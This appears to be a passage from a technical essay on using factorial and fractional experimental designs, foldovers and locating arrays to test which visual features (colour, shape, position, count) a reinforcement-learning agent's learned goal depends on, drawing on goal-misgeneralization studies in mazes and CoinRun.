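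Position, like colour, has no single "changed" value, because the goal could move to most of the maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the goal placed at random in a region of the upper right corner, whose size they varied from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the goal could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

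In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents, whose goal in training, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes that contained a "decision square", where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances together predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was less likely to pursue the cheese as any of these distances grew.

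A tester who moves the cheese changes at least three things that predict the agent's behaviour. Straight-line distance helped to predict the choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps, so matching route lengths alone is not enough. When they lengthened only the route in one pair of mazes, keeping both straight-line distances the same, the agent became far less likely to pursue the cheese. A position test therefore needs to place objects in the corner and elsewhere at equal route lengths and equal straight-line distances from the agent's start. It should also use the same set of positions for every combination of colour, shape and count.

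Other parts of the environment can move with the goal. For example, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains an agent with the goal always in the top right corner and lava in a fixed place, then tests it with both in varying places. A failure in that test could come from either change.

"The corner" may be several features. In CoinRun, the coin was at the right-hand end of the course and next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 episodes where it reached the wall, so it was pursuing a direction rather than the wall.

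### Lost ability or a changed goal?

Suppose an agent pursues yellow lines wherever they are. It reaches them in 90% of episodes when they are in the corner, but in only 60% when they are elsewhere, because the routes are longer. It reaches every other object in 10% of episodes. In a full crossing, the coefficients of colour, shape and their interaction are each 0.16. The coefficients of position, its interactions with colour and with shape, and the three-way interaction are each 0.04. An agent that sometimes pursued all yellow lines and sometimes only those in the corner would produce the same coefficients.

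The time an agent takes is one way to tell the difference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used average episode length to measure ability, but warn that it can mislead because an agent that gets stuck in a minority of mazes could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4. The tester should look at the whole distribution.

Langosco and colleagues tested a more formal method on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid. It compares how probable a path is if it came from an agent heading to some square with how probable it is if it came from a "device", a fixed rule that reacts only to the type of cell in front of it. The probability of coming from an agent was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The method requires a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

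Neither method is sufficient for a conjunctive goal. An agent that pursues only yellow lines may wander when the maze contains only a red line, and it will then look as if it has lost the ability to navigate. The tester can check by adding a yellow line to the same maze. If the agent goes straight to the yellow line, the red line has not disrupted its navigation. The pixel check is still necessary because the agent may have failed to detect the red line.

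A tester with access to the network can look for signs that the agent has detected the object. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of their agent's network track the location of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, this changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it did so in 11%. If such channels respond to an object that the agent then ignores, lack of interest becomes a more likely explanation than failure to see it.

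### More copies mean more accidental contact

Adding objects makes the agent more likely to step on one by accident. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's test, the agent had a 20% chance of stepping on a single invisible object. If it had the same independent chance of stepping on each of three copies, it would step on at least one in 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of episodes.

Suppose an agent always reaches yellow lines and touches anything else only by accident. Its response to other objects is 0.20 when there is one and 0.49 when there are three. In a full crossing, colour, shape and their interaction each have a coefficient of 0.16, and count has a false main effect of −0.11, from which the tester would conclude that the agent prefers objects in groups.

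To correct for this, the tester can run the agent with one invisible object and then with three, in the same places as the visible ones. If c is the contact rate in the control and p is the observed response, the share of episodes in which the agent pursued the object is approximately

(p − c)/(1 − c)

In the example, this gives 1 for yellow lines and 0 for everything else, whatever the count, so the false effect disappears. The control should use the agent under test, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured their 20% on a single agent that was heading for a yellow line. An agent with nothing to pursue may wander longer and touch more objects.

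Comparison with invisible objects can also help detect a weak interest. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often their CoinRun agent would have touched an invisible coin. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end of the course missed randomly placed coins less often than it would have missed invisible ones, so it was not ignoring the coins completely.

Changing the count can also alter the task. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. This shows that the agent pursued keys, but the change also led it to sometimes spend the rest of the episode trying to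 reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen.

### Environments that change one visual feature

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) introduces KAGE-Env, a platform game with 93 adjustable settings. The game draws the scene separately from simulating it, so a tester can change the background, lighting or characters without changing the physics or the reward. Any resulting loss of performance must come from how the agent responds to the new images. The same reasoning applies to the colour and shape of maze objects, but not to their position or count, because changing those changes the maze itself.

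The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings, with ten agents trained for each. Success is reaching a set distance, and there is no goal object, so the results show lost ability and not a changed goal. They still show how much depends on the changed value:

| Change | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|
| black background to purple | 92% |
| one background image to another | 10% |
| seven added shapes that look like the agent | 92% |
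| added characters drawn from 27 designs | 0% |

With the seven look-alikes, the distance travelled fell by only 13%. A yes-or-no measure can make a small loss of ability look like a complete failure, so a maze tester should also record how close the agent came to the object. A fixed rule of always moving right and jumping succeeded 59% of the time, which is another reason to measure how well an agent can do without using what it sees.

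Three of the pairs look like part of a factorial test. Changing the shape of the agent's own character lowered success by 30%, changing its colour lowered it by 14%, and changing both lowered it by 31%. The gap between 31% and the 44% sum of the separate losses does not establish an interaction, because each figure comes from a different group of agents, and the groups' success rates before any change were 70%, 99% and 80%. Measuring the interaction requires testing all four combinations of shape and colour on the same agents. Cherepanov and colleagues also report each agent's best result at any point in training, which is useful for judging a training method but would overstate the ability of one finished agent.

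### Features with more than two values

The value chosen for a changed factor can hide or create an interaction. Suppose one agent pursues lines that are bright in the red channel, and another pursues any line it can see. Both have response rates of 0.90 and 0.10, and the maze has a black background.

| Agent pursues | Changed colour | Colour | Shape | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lines bright in the red channel | red | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
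| lines bright in the red channel | green | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| any visible line | green | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| any visible line | black | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Changing yellow to red hides the first agent's conjunctive goal, because red lines are still bright in the red channel. Changing yellow to black makes the second agent seem to have a conjunctive goal that it doesn't have, because it cannot see black lines on a black background.

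The level a tester switches to can also determine which main effect is larger. Brown and Young publish the parameters of their model, which predicts an agent's values from its training. For an agent trained to convergence on a red diamond, the parameters imply that changing red to blue lowers the object's value by 1.67 on the log-odds scale. Changing the diamond to a plus lowers the object's value by 0.95, while changing the diamond to a ring lowers it by 1.95. Colour therefore has a larger effect than shape if the tester uses a plus, but a smaller one if the tester uses a ring. The two shapes differ because, in the model, training on diamonds raises the value of pluses and lowers that of rings.

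Picking the changed colour at random in each episode does not solve the problem. If half of the changed objects are red and half are green, the first agent in the table has coefficients of 0.10 for colour, 0.30 for shape and 0.10 for the interaction. These are averages that do not describe its behaviour with either colour. The tester should at least record the colour used in each episode and analyse the colours separately.

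A better method is to include all the values in the design. Crossing three colours with two shapes takes six runs, which determine the mean, two coefficients for colour, one for shape and two for their interaction. With four colours, the tester can use two columns of signs, R for the red channel and G for the green:

| Colour | R | G |
|---|---|---|
| yellow | + | + |
| red | + | − |
| green | − | + |
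| black | − | − |

The background cannot be black, because the last colour would be invisible. A grey background makes the lines visible in all three channels, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek saw much more loss of ability with it. For the agent that pursues lines bright in the red channel, R, B and RB each have a coefficient of 0.20, and every term containing G is zero. The test then identifies the channel as well as the shape.

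With this coding, resolution is found by counting the features in each word rather than the letters, so colour counts once whether a word contains R, G or both. The product RG is part of the main effect of colour rather than a two-way interaction, because R and G both describe colour. The word RGBC therefore has four letters but involves only three features: colour, shape and position. With I = RGBC, RG shares its column with BC, the interaction of shape and position, so the design has resolution III.

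With four colours and two values each of shape, position and count, the full crossing has 32 runs. The half-fraction I = RGBCD has 16 runs. Its defining word has five letters but involves only four features, because colour takes two letters, so the resolution is IV. RGB, which is part of the colour-shape interaction, is aliased with CD, the position-count interaction. An agent that pursues only yellow lines has an RGB coefficient of 0.10, so the test would show a false position-count interaction of that size.

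## What should be run next, and when is a fraction worth running at all?

Extra runs can expose a false interaction like that one. The usual advice is to repeat the whole fraction with some of the signs reversed, which statisticians call a foldover. This doubles the number of runs, but a tester with only a few candidate goals left can often choose between them with a single extra run.

### Repeating the fraction with signs reversed

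Reversing a feature means swapping its + and − settings from the first batch. Each reversal changes the sign of every word that contains the feature. *Optimal Foldover Plans for Two-Level Fractional Factorial Designs* (Li and Lin, 2003) uses this to work out what the combined runs can separate. A word stays in the defining relation if the experimenter reverses an even number of its features, because it then has the same sign in both batches, but drops out if the number is odd, because its signs are then opposite.

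| First fraction | Features reversed | Words that remain | Combined runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I = ABC, 4 runs | all three | none | full crossing of three features |
| I = ABD = ACE = BCDE, 8 runs | all five | BCDE | resolution IV |
| I = ABCD, 8 runs | all four | ABCD | the same eight runs again |
| I = ABCD, 8 runs | count only | none | full crossing of four features |
| I = ABCE = BCDF = ADEF, 16 runs | all six | all three | the same sixteen runs again |
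| I = ABCE = BCDF = ADEF, 16 runs | colour only | BCDF | resolution IV, nine clean two-way interactions |

Reversing every feature removes the words with an odd number of letters, so it lifts a resolution III fraction to at least IV. It doesn't remove the four-letter words that limit a resolution IV fraction, so for that fraction the tester should reverse a single feature instead. According to *Construction of Optimal Foldover Designs with the General Minimum Lower-Order Confounding*, Montgomery and Runger pointed out in 1996 that this frees every two-way interaction containing the reversed feature from aliasing with other two-way interactions. A tester who suspects that an agent pursues yellow lines would therefore reverse colour or shape.

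Many software packages reverse every feature by default. Li and Lin searched for the best reversal for each of 77 fractions of 16 or 32 runs, judging the combined runs by minimum aberration. In 52 cases, a different reversal did better than the default. For one resolution IV fraction of seven features in 32 runs, reversing every feature leaves three pairs of two-way interactions tied, while reversing one particular feature gives resolution V.

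In *Discussion*, Peng (2018) reanalyses a real experiment with the same ambiguity as the agent in the half-fraction I = ABC. An analyst measured how long the eye takes to focus, varying seven factors in eight runs. Focusing took 145.4 and 141.8 milliseconds in the two runs where sharpness of vision, distance to the target and illumination were all at +, and between 75.1 and 95.0 milliseconds in the other six. The pattern looks like a conjunction, and any two of the three factors could be responsible, because the sign for illumination was the product of the other two signs in every run.

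Peng's data give coefficients of 10.3 for sharpness, 19.2 for distance and 14.4 for illumination. The course notes *Foldover in 2^(K − p) Designs* (2021) add eight runs with every sign reversed. Averaging both batches gives coefficients of 0.7, 19.0 and 14.7. Nearly all of the apparent effect of sharpness came from interactions, and the notes conclude that the only plausible interaction is between distance and illumination.

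Li and Lin advise treating the two batches as separate blocks, meaning groups of runs whose average level may differ, because the second batch is usually run later. A frozen agent in an unchanged simulator should not drift, but a robot's lighting or gripper might. If the first batch uses I = ABCD and the second uses I = −ABCD, a shift that affects all the later runs equally changes the estimates of ABCD and the overall mean, but not those of the main effects or two-way interactions.

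### Running only the combinations on which the goals disagree

Suppose the tester has run the eight combinations with I = ABCD and the agent went only to the training object. This result fits any goal that requires three of the features, as well as the goal that requires all four. If the tester has reason to consider only "colour, shape and position" and the four-way conjunction, the run +++−, which has three yellow lines in the corner, can distinguish them. An agent pursuing the three-feature goal would go to the lines, while an agent pursuing the four-feature goal would not.

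This run needs few episodes. With rates of 0.90 and 0.10, eleven episodes would mislead the tester only if the agent acted against its goal in at least six of them, which happens about three times in 10,000. However, the three copies raise the rate of accidental contact, so the control with invisible objects matters.

If all five conjunctions are still possible, the four runs to consider are +++−, ++−+, +−++ and −+++. An agent that requires colour, shape and position goes only in the first. A tester who is sure that the agent has a single conjunctive goal can stop as soon as the agent goes in one of them. Without that assumption the tester needs all four, because an agent that pursues yellow lines that are either in the corner or alone would go in both of the first two.

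If gaining a training feature never makes an object less attractive, the original eight runs and four more, on the objects with three training features, determine all sixteen responses. The agent ignored all six objects with exactly two training features, so it would also ignore the four with only one.

The same procedure works after any fraction. The tester lists the goals that still fit the results, writes down what each predicts for the combinations not yet run, and picks the run that splits the list most evenly.

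A tester who wants to estimate the interactions, and not just decide between goals, can still do so with fewer runs than a full foldover. *On the Use of Semi-folding in Regular Blocked Two-level Factorial Designs* describes a result by Mee and Peralta (2000) that repeating only half of the original runs with signs changed generally lets experimenters estimate as many two-way interactions as repeating all of them. In the example, the tester could take the four yellow runs from I = ABCD and reverse count, which gives +++−, ++−+, +−++ and +−−−. Together with the original eight runs, these cover twelve of the sixteen combinations, a size that NIST covers as John's three-quarter designs. The twelve runs are enough to estimate all four main effects and all six two-way interactions, provided that higher interactions are negligible.

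It matters which four runs the tester adds. Adding instead the four runs from the other half in which colour and shape have the same sign would separate AB from CD but leave the other four interactions partly tied.

### Conditional main effects

Wu's method of separating aliases without new runs relies on conditional main effects, such as the effect of colour among lines.

With I = ABCD, the columns for AB and CD are identical. But the columns for colour among lines and position among single objects have a correlation of only 0.5 (a lack of orthogonality that Wu calls the method's "saving grace"), so the data can fit one better than the other.

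The analyst looks for an interaction estimate that is close in size to one of its main effects and merges the two into a single conditional effect. A two-feature conjunction makes these effects equal in size, so the analyst merges the right pair.

But other goals can produce the same equality. In *On the use of conditional main effects for de-aliasing 2k−p designs*, Grima, Rodero and Tort-Martorell (2022) argue that similar size does not justify choosing one aliased interaction over another. They consider the method useful for building models with few terms, but generally not for separating aliases.

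Take an agent that divides its episodes between several goals:

| Pursues | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| single objects in the corner | 40% |
| yellow objects | 20% |
| lines | 20% |
| objects in the corner | 10% |
| single objects | 10% |

The agent's coefficients are 0.10 for colour and for shape, 0.15 for position and for count, and 0.10 for the interaction of position and count. Colour and shape do not interact. With I = ABCD, the estimate for AB = CD is 0.10, the same size as the main effects of colour and shape, so the analyst would wrongly attribute the interaction to that pair. The run +++− would reveal the mistake, because the wrong model predicts a response of 0.70 there and the agent's true response is 0.50.

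The eye-focus experiment shows another limit of conditional main effects. In those eight runs, the column for illumination at one distance is identical to the column for sharpness at that distance. Peng found that the two models fit equally well and asked which to choose. Analyzing conditional main effects could not settle the choice, but the eight reversed runs did. A tester would do better to use conditional main effects to choose the next run than to use them in place of another run.

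### Twelve runs that mix effects only partly

In the fractions described so far, two effects either share a column completely or are orthogonal. In other designs, two effects can be partly correlated. Plackett and Burman published one such design in 1946, with twelve runs for up to eleven features. *Recent Developments in Nonregular Fractional Factorial Designs* (Xu, Phoa and Wong, 2018) explains that each two-way interaction in this design is orthogonal to the main effects of its own two features and has a correlation of 1/3 or −1/3 with every other main effect.

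For the agent that pursues "colour and shape", the size of the false main effect of position then falls from 0.20 to 0.20/3 ≈ 0.07. However, every other feature except colour and shape gets a false effect of the same size, so a test with eleven features has nine false effects, some positive and some negative.

Experimenters long used such designs to estimate main effects only. For example, engineers testing the fatigue life of repaired castings varied seven factors in twelve runs. They concluded that polishing affected fatigue life and, less clearly, that heat treatment did too, but the effect of heat treatment had the opposite sign to earlier work. Hamada and Wu later reanalysed the data with two-way interactions included and found that polishing mattered mainly at one level of the final treatment. A model with polishing and this interaction explained 89% of the variation, compared with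 59% for the original model. The original estimate for heat treatment, −0.258, had included a third of the interaction effect of −0.459.

Hamada and Wu's procedure first selects the large main effects, then considers only interactions that involve at least one of them, and repeats until the model stops changing. Xu and colleagues note that it relies on effect sparsity and heredity. A two-feature conjunction satisfies both, but a four-feature conjunction is a poor match because most of its variation comes from interactions, and the procedure considers only two-feature interactions.

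The twelve runs also contain every combination of any three features, so by the argument used for resolution IV, the design separates any goal that requires one or two features from every other conjunction. For eleven features, a fraction built from generators would need 32 runs to guarantee this whatever the generators' signs. The standard table has a run with every feature at − but none with every feature at +, which is the training combination, so the tester should reverse all the signs to include it.

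### Changing one feature at a time

If the agent's goal is a single conjunction of features, a simpler test needs only k + 1 runs for k features. The tester runs the training combination, then changes each feature on its own, leaving the others as they were in training. The agent stops going to the object exactly when the changed feature is one it requires, so the runs in which it stops show all the features in its goal.

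With four features, this takes five runs of eleven episodes each, or 55 episodes. For an agent with rates of 0.90 and 0.10, the chance of misreading at least one run is less than 0.2%. Each run also stays close to training, so the agent is less likely to lose its ability to navigate than if several features changed at once.

This test is again weak on either-or goals, but the tester can cover them by repeating it with every sign reversed. The reversed set has one run with all the features changed, then one run for each feature with only that feature restored. An agent with an either-or goal starts going again exactly when the restored feature is part of its goal. For four features, the two sets together take 10 of the 16 runs and identify any single conjunction or any single either-or goal.

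The ten runs still can't distinguish some mixtures. An agent that wants either a yellow line or a single object in the corner responds in all ten like one that wants any two of the four features. Only the six remaining runs can separate these two agents.

With many features, a tester who sees each result before choosing the next run can search by repeatedly halving the set of candidates. Suppose there are 100 features and the agent requires two. The tester changes the first 50 together. If the agent still goes, it requires none of them, and the tester changes more. If it doesn't go, the tester restores some of them. Seven runs find one required feature, and at most seven more find the other. With the training combination and three checks, the total is at most 18 runs, compared with 101 for changing one feature at a time. But changing 50 features at once may confuse the agent, and the tester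 could mistake that confusion for the effect of removing a required feature.

### Locating arrays

Software testers often have to fix all their tests in advance. A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of up to t settings appears at least once. As Jin and colleagues explain, this is enough to reveal that some combination causes failures, but generally not which one. Colbourn and McClary introduced locating arrays to identify the faulty combinations. In a locating array, each set of faulty combinations makes a different set of tests fail.

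Testers usually plan for few faulty combinations, each involving few settings. *Using simulated annealing for locating array construction* (2019) covers only the case of at most one fault because testers usually care about that case. *Constrained locating arrays for combinatorial interaction testing* (2018) cites evidence that testing two or three settings at a time reveals most faults.

If an agent's goal is similarly small, the number of runs can grow much more slowly than the number of features. With 100 features again, there are 5,050 goals that require one or two of them, which make about 12.7 million pairs. If every feature is set to + or − at random in each run, any two of these goals predict different behaviour with a probability of at least 1/4 per run. The chances that each pair is still tied after 60 runs add up to less than 2%, so 60 random runs separate every pair with a probability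 above 98%.

Sixty runs can replace the 101 needed for one-at-a-time testing, with no need to wait for results, but the guarantee no longer covers goals that require three or more features. The saving also depends on having many features. With four, changing one at a time takes only five runs and handles conjunctions of every size.

*Detecting arrays for effects of multiple interacting factors* (Colbourn and Syrotiuk, 2024) continues this work for engineered systems in which many factors interact. Most of this work assumes that a test either passes or fails, which does not fit an agent with graded preferences. If an agent goes to yellow lines in 90% of episodes, yellow gems in 50% and red lines in 30%, there is no single way to sort the runs into passes and failures.

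### What a fraction saves

Precision depends on the total number of episodes, so a fraction needs as many episodes as the full crossing to be equally precise. The fraction saves only the work of setting up the combinations it leaves out.

The times below are invented, for a test of four features with 800 episodes in total.

| Test environment | Set-up per combination | Time per episode | Full crossing | Half-fraction |
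|---|---|---|---|---|
| simulator | none | 0.1 seconds | 80 seconds | 80 seconds |
| robot, objects swapped by hand | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 16 hours | 14.7 hours |
| robot, scenes built by hand | 8 hours | 1 minute | 141 hours | 77 hours |

The half-fraction saves nothing in a simulator. It saves 8% when objects are swapped by hand, which is too little to justify aliasing every two-way interaction with another. It saves 45% when scenes are built by hand.

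Published tests suggest how many episodes testers can run in simulation. Brown and Young ran about 8.2 million in all, or 27,600 per agent. The full crossing of eight features has 256 combinations, so running 100 episodes of each would take 25,600 episodes, slightly fewer than they ran per agent.

A full crossing can use one episode per combination instead of 100. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, so the standard error of every coefficient would be at most 0.016, and the main effects and interaction of a two-feature conjunction, at 0.20 each, would be easy to detect. If there are too many features for a full crossing, the tester can set every feature at random in each episode. Over 1,600 episodes, the correlation between any two columns is typically about 0.025, so an interaction of 0.20 shifts any other estimate by only about 0.005.

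An agent that is expensive to run, such as one that calls a large model at every step, raises the cost of each episode but not of set-up. A fraction is then no cheaper than the full design for the same precision, so the tester should first reduce the number of episodes in each combination.

Fractions become worthwhile when set-up is slow and there are many features. If the robot tester in the second row wanted to test eight features, the full crossing would take 56 hours, including 43 of set-up. A quarter-fraction of resolution V would take 24 hours. A sixteen-run fraction of resolution IV would take 16 hours, but only its main effects would be clean.

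Stallrich, Singh and colleagues (2025) faced this kind of problem in *Powerful Foldover Designs*. They wanted to know how eight settings affect a process for making ethylene, but could do only 20 runs, while a full crossing at two levels takes 256. They did not know how many interactions to expect or how large they would be, so they built in the foldover from the start. Half of the runs mirror the other half, which prevents any two-way interaction from biasing a main effect. In simulations, their designs did at least as well as traditional ones when effect sparsity and hierarchy held, and significantly better when they did not. That is encouraging for a tester who suspects a conjunction, which violates hierarchy, although protecting the main effects does not identify the interaction.

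Box and Meyer (1985), in *Some New Ideas in the Analysis of Screening Designs*, use projection to explain why a few runs can be enough when only a few factors matter. In their example, railway engineers tested nine welding factors in sixteen runs. Only two factors seemed to affect the weld's average strength, so the sixteen runs amounted to four repeats of a two-by-two crossing of those factors. Box and Meyer prefer this reasoning to choosing the likely interactions in advance, because an investigator who does not yet know which main effects matter is unlikely to guess the interactions. A tester who suspects a particular conjunction of features has already made such a guess, and can use the fraction to look for other features that matter.

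### Giving different seeds different fractions

A tester with many agents from the same training procedure could also divide the combinations among them. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a fully specified training algorithm to a subspecies of rat and each agent it produces to an individual animal. Agents differ because they start from different random weights and gather different experience. If the tester runs half of the agents on the fraction I = ABCD and the rest on I = −ABCD, together they cover all sixteen combinations, and each agent is a block.

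This works if agents from different seeds differ only in how readily they go to objects in general. Such a difference affects only the mean and the estimate for ABCD, as a difference between batches of runs would. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed can switch an agent from pursuing colour to pursuing shape, so the assumption is doubtful for the agents a goal test is meant to study.

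Suppose one seed pursues yellow objects and runs I = ABCD, while another pursues lines and runs I = −ABCD. Both have rates of 0.90 and 0.10. If the tester analyses the sixteen responses as if they came from one agent, the result is

response = 0.50 + 0.20A + 0.20B + 0.20BCD − 0.20ACD

The main effects suggest an agent that pursues both features, though neither seed produced one. The two three-way interactions come entirely from the difference between the seeds.

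Shorter words make this worse. Suppose there are three features, and one seed pursues the corner and runs I = ABC, while another goes to every object half the time and runs I = −ABC. The combined equation is 0.50 + 0.20C + 0.20AB. Neither agent responds to colour or shape, yet the colour-by-shape interaction is as large as it would be for an agent that pursues yellow lines. When seeds differ in the main effect of a feature in the word that divides the runs, the difference appears as an interaction between the word's other letters, so a shorter word gives a lower-order interaction.

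Assigning many seeds to the halves at random makes these errors smaller. If half of all seeds pursue yellow and half pursue lines, the false BCD interaction is typically about 0.045 with ten seeds in each half and 0.014 with a hundred. The result then describes the training procedure, not any one agent. For example, a mixture of yellow-seekers and line-seekers has the same average responses as a population of additive agents. A real average interaction means that at least some agents have one, but an average of zero could also come from conjunctive and either-or agents whose interactions cancel out.

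Splitting the runs among agents saves little in a simulator, where training an agent usually takes far more compute than testing it. The tester can instead test the agent from every seed on the full crossing and compare the agents directly. When the tests are hard to set up and the question is about one particular agent, that agent has to complete the whole fraction itself.
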